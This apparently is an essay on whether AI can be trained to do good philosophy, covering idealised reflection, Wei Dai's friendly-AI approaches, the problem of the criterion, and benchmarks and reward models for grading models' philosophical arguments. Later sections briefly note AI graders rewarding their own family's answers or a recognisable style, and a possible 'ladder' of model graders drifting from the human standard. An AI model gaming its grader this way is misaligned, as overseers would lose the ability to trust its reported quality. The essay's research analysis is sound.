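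"Longer time" is neutral, and it helps people catch slips, but it also gives them more opportunities to change their minds for other reasons. Suppose that each year a thinker who favours one-boxing has a 2 percent chance of switching to two-boxing, and one who favours two-boxing has a 1 percent chance of switching back. After a few centuries, the thinker has about a two-thirds chance of being a two-boxer, whichever side they started on. This figure depends only on how persuasive the thinker finds each side, which may have little to do with which side is right. The thinker also still changes sides about once every 75 years, so their conclusion depends on when the reflection ends.

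If a thinker has a 0.5 percent chance each year of adopting a dogma that they will then never give up, the chance that they have adopted it after a thousand years is over 99 percent. Long reflection thus favours views that people rarely leave. People keep some of these views because the arguments for them are good, and others because the views include a rule against reconsidering them.

"Open debate" might mean that anybody can say anything. This exposes mistakes that a lone thinker would miss, but it also lets a gifted orator convince the others of nonsense. To exclude manipulation, we have to define it. Carlsmith considers testing whether the persuasion would have worked whatever its content. This test identifies the orator who can convince people of anything, but it also counts against people's attachment to their home towns, since most would have become attached to a different town if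 they had grown up there.

The test also misses some possible cases of manipulation. Carlsmith imagines a novel that regularly turns altruists into egoists, though it contains no falsehoods or logical errors. It works because of its content, and its readers believe it has shown them a better way to live. An altruist who knows this has to decide whether idealised reflection includes reading the novel. That seems to depend on whether egoism is an insight or a mistake, which is the sort of question reflection was supposed to answer.

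Adding participants doesn't remove the need for good ones. If 101 people judge a yes-or-no question independently and each has a 60 percent chance of being right, the majority is right about 98 percent of the time. If each has a 40 percent chance, the majority is right only about 2 percent of the time. People in a debate influence each other, so these figures don't carry over exactly, but a large debate can strengthen shared errors as well as shared good sense.

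### Why idealise at all?

In 2005 the philosopher David Enoch asked why anybody who accepts a definition like (D) should idealise. If we want to know the time, it makes sense to trust someone with good eyesight and an accurate watch, because that person's judgments will match the actual time. But on (D), there is no independent fact for the thinkers' judgments to match, so it is unclear why we should prefer the opinions of well-informed people to those of drunk people.

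The American philosopher David Sobel replied in 2009 that information can matter even if nothing is valuable independently of what people want. For example, someone might want to drink from a glass because they believe it contains gin, when it contains petrol. They don't really want what is in the glass. Information corrects the desire by showing them what the option is.

Carlsmith accepts examples like this but thinks that idealisation usually has to do much more. His character Giovanni believes that it is wrong to let a child drown to save an expensive suit, that it is permissible to buy a suit instead of giving the money to save a distant child, and that there is no moral difference between the two cases. Giovanni may learn more about suits or children and still not know which of these beliefs to give up.

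Dorsey, a philosopher at the University of Kansas, argues that both critics and defenders of idealisation have overlooked that it can play very different roles. Correcting a belief about petrol and resolving Giovanni's conflict look like different tasks, and idealisation's success at the first is little reason to trust it with the second. Newcomb's problem is more like Giovanni's conflict, because both sides already know how accurate the predictor is and what the boxes may contain, so "full information" about the puzzle gives them nothing new.

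### Could anyone be fully informed?

Sobel argued in 1994 that the idea of a fully informed self may not make sense, and Connie Rosati made a related argument in 1995. To compare two lives, an ideal self would have to know what each is like from the inside, but ignorance of one life may be part of what the other is like. Someone who has lived in a city can't then experience village life as a villager who has never heard of cities does. The person's memories could be erased between lives and all restored at the end, but memories of such different outlooks might not add up to a single preference. Rosati added that what people can appreciate depends on their character. A self that could appreciate every kind of life might have such a different character that its preferences would no longer carry authority for the original person.

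The order in which a person hears arguments may also affect what they conclude. Someone already convinced by the dominance argument for taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem can't find out how the case for taking one box would have struck them if they had heard it first. Ten books about the problem can be read in 3,628,800 orders. Perhaps nearly all of these lead to the same conclusion, but if they don't, specifying that the idealised person has read all ten books doesn't determine which conclusion they reach.

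Carlsmith also worries that a fully informed self would be very strange. He imagines "galaxy Joe", a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, whose ideal world consists of light bouncing between tiny mirrored machines. The machines compute something that Carlsmith lacks the concepts to understand and that probably isn't conscious. Carlsmith is inclined to create a world of happy puppies instead, and galaxy Joe tells him this would be a terrible mistake. He can't tell whether galaxy Joe sees something precious that he can't see, or has simply become an alien. A developer would have the same trouble with a vastly improved philosopher who gave an incomprehensible argument for taking one box.

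### Repairing the definition

One repair is to use only conditions that hardly anyone disputes, such as being sober, facing no threats and having time to finish an argument. These exclude plenty of bad thinking, and one-boxers and two-boxers can both accept them, but they leave many ideal thinkers who disagree with each other. Horne, a philosopher at Cambridge, recognises that idealising produces too many ideal selves, and argues that our actual self is completely free to choose which of them has authority. This may suit someone deciding how to live. But in Newcomb's problem a one-boxer is likely to find the one-boxing self wiser, and would then be choosing the conditions on the basis of a verdict about the problem.

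Yudkowsky's own repair is to let the reflectors revise the conditions. He grants that "one cannot bootstrap from a vacuum", but thinks the first procedure only has to work well enough to ask which procedure people would prefer. The advantage is that the developer can make some mistakes about C without making them permanent. But revision can fail, as with the 100 voters, where either starting rule would have kept itself in place. Yudkowsky saw this danger too, and decided that some of his rules for balancing people's wishes were unsuitable for the starting procedure, because people who have to compromise over everything will find it almost impossible to agree to stop compromising.

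Some defenders suggest reflecting in small steps, with the person at each step approving the next. A developer may well trust a version of themselves who has had another week to think, that version may trust one with a further week, and so on. A thousand years contains about 52,000 such steps. The developer could endorse the first version and still recoil from the last, and it wouldn't be clear whether the reflection had gone wrong or the developer just hadn't thought long enough to understand the result.

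A more promising repair is to look for agreement across many idealisations. Carlsmith thinks none of his remotely plausible idealised selves would want to devote their resources to eating bricks. He can therefore call doing so a mistake without knowing which of those selves, if any, has special authority. A developer could treat "other adults are conscious" in the same way.

Somebody still has to decide which idealisations to include. If a verdict must hold under all of them, adding another can shorten the list of agreed verdicts but never lengthen it. A list based on every conceivable procedure, including brainwashing, would be empty. We can exclude brainwashing without much controversy, which is enough to get agreement about bricks and other minds but probably not about Newcomb's problem. Some defenders are content to pick at random among the results of decent procedures. This is sensible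 for choosing a future, since many different futures could be wonderful, but it amounts to guessing if only one answer to Newcomb's problem is correct.

### Philosophy that humans would endorse

Carlsmith later defines human-like philosophy as the kind that humans would endorse on reflection, and no longer claims that the result must be objectively correct. His example is the use of pigs in medical experiments. People could extend their present moral practices to this case in several ways, and perhaps none is uniquely right. They may still want an AI to extend those practices as they would, because that way is their own. He suspects that some questions outside ethics are similar, such as whether an old concept still applies after science has changed our picture of the world.

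Enoch's question is much less of a problem if the aim is to do philosophy as humans would, because it then makes sense to consult human reflection. The AI's philosophy doesn't have to match ours exactly. Carlsmith imagines an AI that extends a slightly alien concept, "schmonesty", by a slightly alien method, "schmilosophy". It might still behave honestly in all the cases that matter. Carlsmith can leave many questions about ideal reflection open because he isn't trying to design a system that people could trust to reflect and change itself without limit.

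The drawback is that human-like philosophy may be wrong on any question that has a right answer. If humans would still endorse a fallacy after reflection, an AI that copied them faithfully would commit it too. Two-boxers in Newcomb's problem claim that taking both boxes is correct, not just that humans would endorse it, so showing that most people would favour taking one box after reflection wouldn't refute them.

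The remaining circularity is in the words "on reflection". They can't mean just any reflection, since a brainwashed person who thinks for a year may still endorse what the brainwashing instilled. Carlsmith's own example of manipulation, in which the wording of a system's question decides the answer, makes this problem hard to dismiss. Suppose that after a month's thought the person would stand by whichever answer the wording had produced. To know which answer the person endorses on reflection, the system must already know which wording was manipulative, and that is what it was trying to find out. Human-like philosophy reduces the circularity, since many cases don't depend on the exact form of reflection, but doesn't remove it for manipulation, the case he considers most urgent.

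In his 2021 essay, Carlsmith had already concluded that no hypothetical self has final authority. He treats his possible selves as advisers and thinks he has to choose which of them to listen to, and that he partly creates himself by choosing. This answer is attractive for a person deciding what to value, but a developer would be choosing advisers for millions of users, many of whom might prefer different ones.

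Yudkowsky warned in 2004 against extrapolating a friend's wishes beyond the point where the friend would readily agree. He said we shouldn't believe a politician who claims to follow a person's volition while that person protests. A company that trained a two-boxing model could likewise tell a one-boxing user that they would agree with the model after a thousand years of thought. Neither the user nor the company could check this claim.

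## How the problem was put to AI, 2010–2021

A company that understood what makes philosophical reasoning good could check its model's answers without guessing what its users would think after a thousand years. In *Metaphilosophical Mysteries* (2010), Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for an early proposal for digital money, argued that building a powerful AI that stays friendly to people seems to require either this understanding or answers to the philosophical questions. He wasn't optimistic that people would achieve either in the few decades he thought they had. But he thought understanding philosophical reasoning might be slightly easier than answering all the questions, or at least that fewer people had tried it.

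Dai found it odd that humans can do philosophy at all. They started with no concept of probability, developed a detailed theory of rational belief and choice, and then began to find faults in that theory. Foragers faced no selection pressure for this ability. Perhaps nearly every kind of mind can do philosophy, perhaps the ability is a side effect of something else that evolution favoured, or perhaps humans were just lucky. Dai didn't know how to tell. If it was luck, developers could build a very capable system that lacks the ability, and they wouldn't be able to tell from its other achievements.

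A commenter pointed out that a question stops counting as philosophy once it gets a definite answer, as happened when physics and psychology became sciences. This makes philosophy look less successful than it has been. But it also means the questions still called philosophical are the ones that have not been settled by the methods that worked on the others, so past successes are weak evidence that these can be settled too.

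Dai's example of an intelligent mind that can't do philosophy is a machine that updates its beliefs by the rules of probability, starting from the "universal prior". This prior gives some probability to every hypothesis that a computer program can express, and more to those with shorter programs. If the universe follows a law that no program can express, the machine starts by giving that law a probability of zero. Each piece of evidence only multiplies the probability by some factor, so it stays at zero and the machine never accepts the law.

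Dai asked how anyone could tell that this machine is defective, even though it seems obvious. Humans who call it blind are using their own judgment as the criterion, and by the machine's own judgment nothing is wrong with it. One-boxers and two-boxers are in a similar position, since each side can say that the other can't see the decisive point.

### Black boxes and white boxes

In *Three Approaches to “Friendliness”* (2013), Dai described three ways to build an AI that will face unsolved philosophical problems:

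- **Normative AI:** the builders solve all the problems themselves and program in the solutions.
- **Black-box metaphilosophical AI:** the system uses the minds of human philosophers to solve the problems, and the builders don't need to understand what those philosophers do.
- **White-box metaphilosophical AI:** the builders understand philosophy well enough to write it as an algorithm.

Dai thought that people would probably have to become much more intelligent before they could get any of these approaches right. The builders of a normative AI would have to foresee every philosophical problem it might meet until the end of the universe. White-box builders would need a breakthrough, and he saw no sign of one, although few people had looked. Black-box builders would have trouble testing something they didn't understand. In some black-box designs, such as Christiano's simulated brain that reflects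 for centuries, the AI would also have to become extremely powerful before it could run the simulation and learn what it was supposed to value.

A commenter replied that such an AI could protect the definition of its goal before working out what the definition implied. People could meanwhile test the philosophical part in the usual way, because it would consist of humans. This division of the engineering is reasonable, but ordinary tests of a few simulated humans wouldn't show whether the conclusions they reached after several centuries were any good.

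The white-box design resembles methodism, because the system starts from a general procedure and accepts whatever verdicts follow. But its builders may be particularists. Dai hoped to find the procedure by understanding how humans do philosophy, which requires picking out examples of humans doing it well. Suppose the finished algorithm recommends taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but its builders are confident that they should take only one. They must then decide whether the algorithm has a bug or their own view was wrong, and they can't use the algorithm to settle the question.

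The black-box design resembles particularism in that nobody writes down a criterion. But a particularist starts from particular verdicts, such as "other adults are conscious", whereas black-box builders accept a sweeping general rule, such as "whatever these ten philosophers conclude is correct", before seeing the conclusions. The builders would be methodists if they chose the philosophers by their scores in a logic exam, and particularists if they chose them because their past essays seemed right.

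Dai's categories don't match Chisholm's because Dai was classifying how machines might work, while Chisholm was classifying ways to justify a starting point. We can know that a company relies on a black box without knowing why the company trusts what is inside it.

### Answers that may or may not be final

In *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* (2019), Dai described philosophy as what people do with questions they have no other established method for answering. He suggested that it may be able to solve any kind of problem, but very slowly. A proof can end a debate in mathematics, but after any given number of rounds of argument in philosophy, some questions may still be unsettled.

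He compared philosophy to an idealised computer, described by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, that can go back and change its output. It solves a problem if it eventually writes the right answer and never changes it. For example, to find out whether a program will ever stop, the computer could write "no", run the program, and change the answer to "yes" if the program stops. It changes its answer at most once, and its final answer is always right. But even if "no" has been on the screen for a million years, an observer who sees only the screen can't tell whether it is the final answer.

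On this view, philosophers could eventually reach the truth without a criterion for recognising it. That is somewhat reassuring for humanity as a whole, but much less so for a developer who has to release a model this year and wants to know whether its current answers are right.

Developers could try training a model to imitate philosophers. Dai divided philosophers' reasoning into three activities: proposing arguments, evaluating them, and changing how they do both as they learn. The first and third are hard to imitate, because there are few examples of philosophers having new ideas and nobody can directly observe how thinking about an argument changes a person's later judgments. Developers might instead train a model to imitate only the evaluations, then search for the arguments it rates most highly. Dai thought this could conceivably work, but he saw no way to be confident that leaving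 out the other two activities was safe.

He also argued that developers who don't understand philosophy have no good way to know that a copy is accurate enough. A model trained on philosophers' judgments from before 1969 might have matched those judgments perfectly and still responded quite differently from philosophers to Newcomb's problem, which Nozick published that year.

One commenter suggested building better and better models of philosophy and testing them against each other and against human reasoning kept out of their training. If the models kept agreeing as they improved, people could gradually come to trust them. Dai answered that the models might fail on whole classes of problems that nobody would test for because nobody had thought of them yet.

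Another commenter doubted that anyone could understand philosophy in general before solving many particular problems in it, just as walking is easier than programming a robot to walk. Dai replied that humans already do philosophy, if slowly, and that a general method can be easier to find than a particular answer. For instance, he said, programmers who have a good decision theory could build an AI that solves a complicated decision problem they don't understand. This can happen, but the example assumes that the programmers can recognise a good decision theory, and one-boxers and two-boxers disagree about which decision theories are good.

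### Worley's appeal to purpose

In *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment*, Gordon Seidoh Worley (2018) explicitly connected the problem of the criterion to the problem of making an artificial general intelligence (AGI) act in line with human interests. He argued that nobody can know anything reliably without already knowing something reliably, so researchers have to assume something. Since they can't assess how likely their basic assumptions are to be true, he proposed choosing the ones least likely to make a dangerous plan look safe. Rejecting a plan that would have worked only delays the benefits of AI, whereas trusting one that fails could be catastrophic.

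Worley recommended leaving open the question of whether moral facts exist, because an AI built on the mistaken assumption that they do might treat arbitrary principles as facts and impose them on people. An AI that leaves the question open can still change its view.

Worley's other example is whether an AGI would have a mind. He recommended assuming that it would, because he expected safety methods that work only on a system's code and behaviour to fail. He argued that a measure of good behaviour tends to become less accurate when developers optimise for it, and that earlier attempts to program intelligence by hand had proved too complex. Otherwise it would look safer to assume that an AGI has no mind, since such methods should work whether or not it has one. His recommendation therefore depends on whether these claims about how AI works are true, and doesn't follow from the aim of avoiding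 disaster alone.

In January 2021 Worley gave a more general argument, using the example of someone who wants to know whether an object is a sandwich and adopts a precise definition that requires it to be exactly three inches tall. They then need to know that their ruler is accurate, that they have read it correctly, and eventually how they know that anything is true. Worley thought that every proposed answer begs the question. He called taking anything on trust "particularism", and treated methodism as the special case in which the thing taken on trust is a criterion. Both views rest on assumptions, but merging them hides a difference that matters to developers. Someone who assumes the average-return rule has settled every problem like Newcomb's, rather than the single problem that an assumed verdict would settle.

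Worley concluded that people can't use what they know to justify their starting assumptions, so they must choose them based on what they care about, and that knowledge is good or bad only relative to some purpose. He didn't think this allows people to believe whatever they like. He thought that for most people, most of the time, the purpose should be to predict what they will observe. He also thought people should remember that the problem remains unsolved, so that they notice when an assumption that served one purpose fails to serve another.

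A sequel that October applied the idea to ordinary disagreements and to AI. Alice may accept everything Bob says about nutrition and still refuse to eat vegetables because she dislikes the taste. Worley also cited a result by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann, which implies that an AI can't learn what people want from their behaviour without some assumption about how they choose. For example, someone who takes only the opaque box in Newcomb's problem may want money and think that one-boxing will get it, or may want to stay poor and choose badly.

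The most direct objection, from a discussion of *Outline of metarationality*, is that people need to know about the world to know what is useful. If so, replacing "Is it true?" with "Is it useful?" leaves a question that is no easier to answer. Willis (2026), in *Pragmatism's Evaluation Problem*, similarly argues that pragmatists, who judge beliefs by how well they turn out, need stable standards for judging this, or their verdicts will be arbitrary. In Newcomb's problem, for example, a one-boxer and a two-boxer may both want to give users advice that serves them well, but they disagree about which advice does.

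### Nobody starts with an empty mind

The first commenter on the 2021 essay reached much the same practical conclusion as Worley but denied that there had ever been a problem. He argued that children are already thinking when they pick up the word "truth", and that they refine it because it helps them understand the world and deal with other people. In his view, the argument that there is a problem depends on imagining a person with an empty mind who has to define the word before they can begin to think. He asked what harm there was in doing something without a justification.

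Worley answered that truth is only the classical example, and that the same difficulty arises if people talk about belief or prediction instead. This doesn't fully answer the objection, which applies to those words too. The commenter is right that nobody needs a criterion to start. A child learns to recognise dogs without one, as reliabilists also say. But how people learned a word doesn't settle what to do when competent users disagree, as one-boxers and two-boxers do about what is "rational", though both learned the word in the ordinary way.

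Another critic said that people should ask why they want to know what a sandwich is before trying to answer. On this view, their purpose determines the right answer, and once they have achieved that purpose there is nothing left to explain. Worley agreed about the role of purpose but still wanted to understand how knowledge works. A third participant pointed out that some people value truth for its own sake, and that the critic's approach does not help them with questions that have no practical consequences, such as which interpretation of quantum mechanics is correct.

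### Demski's four problems

Abram Demski's objection was that Worley had combined several problems under one name. He separated four:

1. **Answering the sceptic.** If knowledge requires certainty, people may know nothing. Demski thought this had little force against anyone who holds beliefs with probabilities, because they never claimed certainty.
2. **The regress of justification.** This is the trilemma from Agrippa's modes: assume something, argue in a circle or go on forever. It is a problem only for someone who demands that justification avoid all three.
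3. **Where knowledge comes from.** People and animals evidently know some things, and scientists can study how this happens. A theory of learning should also explain how people could have learned that theory, but this is a further test of it and no reason to despair.
4. **What to believe.** People want to know how they ought to form and revise their beliefs.

Demski warned that people who think they have solved one of these problems will believe they have solved the others, and will misapply impossibility proofs for one to the others. On the regress, he largely agreed with an essay by Yudkowsky, which advises people to examine their basic principles with the best reasoning they have and change any that fail. He admitted that the essay gives no test for distinguishing this from bad circular reasoning.

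The participant who had defended valuing truth objected that people who follow this advice from different starting points may never agree. Demski replied that no theory can always bring everyone to the truth, so it's unfair to fault any one theory for this. The participant answered that agreement is still worth wanting, and that people who can't expect it have less right to call those who disagree with them irrational. This seems correct, and it would apply to a company that calls a rival's one-boxing model irrational.

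Worley accepted much of Demski's criticism. He said he had confused the problem of the criterion with the broader idea that all knowledge is uncertain and depends on purposes, and that he was most interested in where knowledge comes from. He now explained the role of purpose by comparing minds to control systems. A thermostat discards almost everything about a room except whether it is too cold, and what it keeps depends on what it is for. This plausibly explains why minds notice some things and not others, but it doesn't show that a thermostat's reading is accurate only relative to a purpose.

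They still disagreed about the regress. Demski thought that Worley accepted both the demands on justification and the proof that they contradict each other, when the sensible response was to give up one of the demands. In January 2022 Worley argued that the problem of the criterion isn't an open problem, because philosophers have shown that it has no solution, much as Alan Turing showed that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will stop. A commenter knew of no accepted mathematical framework in which anyone had proved this, as Gödel had proved his theorems, and warned that informal arguments for impossibility tend to contain hidden premises. For example, for most of the twentieth century nearly everyone accepted that correlations alone could never establish causes, but the arguments mostly considered two variables and failed when researchers considered three or more.

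Demski then gave a short proof that the demands behind the regress are inconsistent, but he didn't think it captured the whole problem. He added that the formal version could just as well be Gödel's theorems, or the obstacle that Löb's theorem poses to agents trusting their successors. These results rule out different things, and none of them shows that all ways of telling good philosophy from bad are equally poor.

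### Which problem the developer has

A developer mainly faces Demski's last problem, in a form that concerns someone else's reasoning: by what standard should training reward a model's arguments?

Giving up on certainty doesn't tell the developer what to do. Someone who thinks two-boxing is 60 percent likely to be right has answered the sceptic, but a one-boxing colleague may put it at 30 percent, and neither figure gives the other person a reason to adopt it. Dropping one of the demands on justification doesn't help them either. If they allow circular support, for example, each can have a coherent set of beliefs that supports their own answer.

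Research into where a model's answers come from is more useful, since it can expose flattery. But some causes don't discredit the answers they produce. Suppose one model one-boxes in Newcomb's problem because its reasoning is based on what kind of person tends to end up rich, and another two-boxes because its reasoning is based on what its choice can change. Even if both explanations were complete and accurate, a one-boxer and a two-boxer would still disagree about which model had learned to reason well.

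The same gap affects white-box AI. If researchers described exactly how philosophers think, they would have explained where philosophical opinions come from, and they could write the description as an algorithm. But to call the result good philosophy, they would also need a reason to think these philosophers reason as they should.

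## Grading philosophy without an answer key, 2022–2026

Nobody has shown that philosophers reason as they should, but developers train models on philosophical questions. In mathematics they can avoid this problem, because a program can compare a model's final answer with the correct one and award 1 point for a match and 0 otherwise. Training on these scores has helped the best models get nearly perfect results on some very hard tests.

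For requests with no correct answer, developers commonly use a method that Long Ouyang and colleagues described in 2022. People say which responses they prefer, and developers train a separate "reward model" to predict those preferences, then use its predictions as training scores. When the response is an argument about free will, the score predicts how someone would judge it, so its usefulness depends partly on whether good judges of philosophy judge such arguments similarly.

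### How far expert graders agree

Cooper and colleagues had their raters score critiques from 0 to 1 on several qualities, including how central the attacked claims are, how far the critique refutes them, and how much of what it says is true. One of their texts claims to derive an "ought" from an "is":

(1) Aunt Dahlia thinks that Bertie has a moral duty to marry Madeline, so that he ought to.

(2) Everything she believes is true.

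(3) So Bertie ought to marry Madeline.

According to one critique, (1) already contains an "ought". Three raters gave this critique overall scores of 0, 0 and 0.05, because (1) is only about what Aunt Dahlia believes. According to another critique, the hidden "ought" is in (2), which implies that whenever she believes people ought to do something, they ought to do it. The same raters gave that critique 0.95, 1 and 1.

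To measure agreement more generally, four raters independently scored 52 critiques, and two others scored some of them. They then spent seven or eight hours discussing the scores in meetings, where they were told to change a score only for reasons related to the arguments. Each rater's scores differed from the final group average by a weighted average of 0.08 to 0.13 before discussion and 0.06 to 0.07 after. Raters sometimes agreed closely about a critique's strength while disagreeing about whether its conclusion was true, which is encouraging for a developer who wants to reward arguments rather than conclusions.

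Many of the large disagreements arose because raters read a text differently, and discussion resolved most of these. Three remained large. One was about a critique suggesting that a person born without legs and a person whose government removes their legs at birth are equally unfree. Its scores ranged from 0.35 to 0.78, depending partly on how compelling the rater found the comparison. Cooper and colleagues admit that if a text depends on one-boxing in Newcomb's problem and a critique simply rejects one-boxing, the rater has to take a side.

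GPT-5, the best model they tested in 2025, came fairly close to the experts. On the 209 critiques that both Cooper and Caspar Oesterheld rated, Oesterheld's scores differed from Cooper's first scores by 0.139 on average, and GPT-5's by 0.208. Newer models may well have closed this gap.

But closing it wouldn't mean quite what a high score means in mathematics. If the final group averages on the 52 critiques were exactly right, a perfect judge would still be 0.126 away from Cooper's first scores. A model that got closer than that would be better at predicting Cooper and worse at judging arguments. (Her scores after double-checking were much nearer the average, so a developer can raise the ceiling by paying for more care.)

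### Disputes over the rubric

A developer could instead ask experts what a good answer should contain. *MoReBench* (2025) did this for 1,000 moral dilemmas. Fifty-three experts, most with doctorates, wrote 23,018 criteria, such as naming a relevant consideration or explaining a trade-off. They weighted each criterion from −3 for a serious fault to +3 for something essential. A second expert reviewed every rubric. A model then checks which criteria a response meets.

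Two experts who checked the same responses agreed well, with a kappa of 0.75 (0 is the agreement expected by chance, and 1 is perfect agreement). This shows that experts can tell whether a response meets a criterion, but not that they would have chosen the same criteria.

The rubrics also don't seem to favour one side of a dilemma. For 30 cases, one group of experts wrote high-quality essays for an assigned conclusion, and another group wrote them for the opposite conclusion. The essays averaged 0.53 and 0.55, not a statistically significant difference. A similar rubric for Newcomb's problem could give points for noting the predictor's accuracy, noting that the contents of the boxes are fixed, and justifying the weight given to each. Good essays on both sides could then score well, but only because the rubric wouldn't assess which weighting is correct.

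On the original scoring, frontier models did less well than their general abilities might suggest. Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, drew a much more cheerful conclusion from the same dilemmas. They pointed out that the philosophers had written rubrics while the models had written essays, so they asked models to write rubrics too. They then measured how many of the human criteria, by weight, each model's rubric covered:

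| Model | Human criteria covered by its rubric | Score for its essays |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.0% | 70.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.0% | 68.2% |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 86.2% | 53.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.6% | 71.9% |
| LLaMA 3.2 3B | 81.2% | 54.4% |

It's fair to compare people and models on the same task, and an essay can be good without mentioning everything. But the middle column barely distinguishes the models, and LLaMA 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, beats Gemini 2.5 Pro there. Zhu and Lazar infer that even small models know most of the relevant considerations. Alternatively, a long list of sensible points might cover most of the rubric for almost any dilemma. Scoring each list against the rubric for a different dilemma would help show which explanation is right.

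Zhu and Lazar also found that 44 percent of the human rubrics broke the benchmark's own rule about how general a criterion should be. Rewriting those rubrics to follow the rule raised the models' scores by 18.4 points on average. The essays hadn't changed, so whether the models were mediocre or good at moral reasoning depended on which rubrics were right. Zhu and Lazar started from the rule and corrected the experts' criteria to fit it. A defender of the experts could argue that the experts knew what mattered in each case and that the rule was too strict.

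Some tests come closer to having an answer key because their questions are about what a given theory implies. Zheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) note in *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* that judges with different views of what law is can reach different decisions from the same statutes. Their benchmark tests whether models understand such views and can apply them. *MoReBench* similarly has 150 examples that require reasoning within one of five moral theories. These are useful tests of skill, but a model could pass all of them, and correctly state that dominance recommends taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem, without having a good way to decide whether to follow dominance.

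### Does training on checkable questions carry over?

The lack of an answer key would matter less if a model that learned to reason well about mathematics also reasoned well about everything else. *Where and What to Reward?* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tested part of this idea by training copies of a four-billion-parameter model on 5,000 prompts each, varying only the prompts and the source of the reward. The first column of results shows accuracy on competition mathematics problems. The other two show performance on tests of open-ended conversation, in which a judge model compares the trained model's responses with another model's.

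| Training | MATH500 | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6% | 4.3% | 26.5% |
| Maths, with answers checked | 79.8% | 29.9% | 64.2% |
| Maths, with a reward model | 78.8% | 34.3% | 65.8% |
| Conversation, with a reward model | 79.2% | 61.2% | 79.4% |

Training on checked maths carried over to conversation, but only to a limited extent. A related model that trained on 46 times as many checkable questions, from many subjects, did no better on AlpacaEval than the one that trained on 5,000 maths problems. More impressively, a model that trained only on conversation, and never saw a correct answer, improved at maths about as much as one whose answers were checked.

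Training models directly on philosophy with a reward model may improve their reasoning generally, but "better" in the last two columns means that a model judge preferred the responses. When Yin and colleagues used a different judge, the conversation-trained model's AlpacaEval score fell from 61.2 to 21.9 percent, although it still beat the models trained on checked answers. A preference for a response is also weak evidence that its philosophy is sound, since people may well prefer an essay that agrees with them about Newcomb's problem.

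The training method also affects whether mathematical skill carries over to other tasks. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) compared models trained on mathematics by reinforcement learning with models trained by supervised fine-tuning, which means imitating examples. The skills of the first group carried over much better, while the fine-tuned models often got worse at tasks outside mathematics. A developer who wants skills to carry over should therefore probably not rely on training a model to copy worked proofs.

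Evidence closer to philosophy is mixed. Cooper and colleagues let several models reason at length before judging critiques. Claude Opus 4.1's error fell slightly, from 0.090 to 0.086, and Claude Sonnet 4's rose from 0.098 to 0.112, with margins of error of about 0.02. Random scoring produces an error of 0.173. Their best guess is that models learn to reason at length mainly on maths and programming, and that what they learn doesn't generalise to conceptual questions. *MoReBench* reports that scores on maths, programming and science tests don't predict scores for moral reasoning.

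However, Cooper and colleagues found that models with greater general ability also judged critiques better. The two findings are compatible, since judging a short critique is a different task from working through a dilemma. Neither isolates the effect of training on checkable questions. To do that, a developer would have to give otherwise identical models different amounts of this training, then have experts grade their philosophy without knowing which model wrote it. Even this would only measure how much the training improved the experts' opinion of the model's philosophy.

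### A ladder of graders

In *Can AI do philosophy?*, a 2026 guest essay for the research organisation Forethought, Bentham's Bulldog gives odds of about 60 percent that the world could in principle build AI systems that discover the right answers to important moral questions. One proposal in the essay is an "escalating ladder", in which human philosophers grade models and developers modify the models to score better, until some are better philosophers than most people. Those models grade the next generation, which grades the one after, and so on. The graders assess how well a model reasons, not whether they agree with it.

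The ladder starts on the particularist side of Chisholm's dilemma. Philosophers judge particular pieces of reasoning, and nobody has to write down what makes them good. But someone has to choose the philosophers, and from the second rung upwards people follow the general rule of accepting whatever the previous generation of models approves.

The plan depends on graders being able to recognise philosophy better than their own. Bentham's Bulldog is surely right that it's easier to see that Derek Parfit, the British moral philosopher, did very good work than to do work at his level. Something similar happens in other subjects, such as mathematics, where many more people can check the proof of a hard theorem line by line than could have discovered it.

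A proof is easy to check because each line either follows or it doesn't. Checking that a chess move is the best one available is about as much work as finding it, because a player has to consider the replies, the replies to those, and the alternatives. Philosophical arguments can be similarly hard to check, because a good argument has to survive every objection, and an objection counts only if it survives every reply. A reader can admire Parfit's precision and originality without settling whether he was right. Admirers may also be relying on his reputation, and a new model won't have one.

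Errors of recognition also occur on easy work. In one of its largest mistakes on the dataset, Claude Opus 4, a 2025 model, gave the critique of Aunt Dahlia's argument 0.9, while the human raters scored it at or near 0. It praised the critique for noticing the "ought" in (1). If it had been grading its successors, it would have rewarded them for making the same mistake. Cooper and colleagues got models to think more thoroughly by showing them examples, but this prevented only some of these failures.

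Zhu and Lazar's results give the premise some indirect support. Models listed many more of the considerations that belong in a good essay than they included in their own essays, so they may know more about what to look for than their writing shows. But a grader also has to judge how well an essay handles those considerations, and listing them doesn't test that ability.

Even a high chance of success at each generation of graders may not be enough. Suppose each generation has a 95 percent chance of passing on the original standard, independently of the others, and nobody recovers a lost standard. The chance that the standard survives ten generations is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 percent. To raise that to 95 percent, each generation would need a chance of about 99.5 percent.

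If there is also a 20 percent chance at each step that somebody restores a lost standard, the probability that the tenth generation has it rises to about 81 percent. In mathematics, an answer key would reveal the loss. In philosophy, the original human graders could check for it by reading the latest models' work, but the plan is meant to produce philosophy that they might not be able to follow.

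Real failures also wouldn't be independent. Models tend to favour answers from their own family, and a small preference for elegant prose could grow as it passed from one grader to the next. Cooper and colleagues warn that the long critiques they wrote themselves are nearly all strong, while critiques by models are disproportionately weak. A model could therefore do well on their dataset by recognising the style.

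Bentham's Bulldog suggests training several models to do the grading and trusting the conclusions they converge on. Convergence is good evidence if the models could easily have reached different conclusions. If the same ten philosophers graded the first generation of every model, the models might agree only because they inherited those philosophers' taste. A developer could learn more by starting one ladder with one-boxers and another with two-boxers. If both led to the same answer to Newcomb's problem, that would be impressive. If each led back to the view it started from, the developer would know that the graders had rewarded agreement with their own views. Bentham's Bulldog accepts that the ladder might fail in a related way, because an ideal Kantian and an ideal utilitarian might be equally competent and never converge.

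### Choosing reasoners by their record elsewhere

The essay considers another plan more promising and credits it to Carl Shulman. Developers would train several highly capable systems with different rules of reasoning. For example, some might rely more on intuitions, favor simplicity more strongly over fit with the data, or prefer intuitions about general principles to intuitions about cases. Developers would find which system did best on checkable questions in subjects such as mathematics, physical science and forecasting, then trust its answers to philosophical questions.

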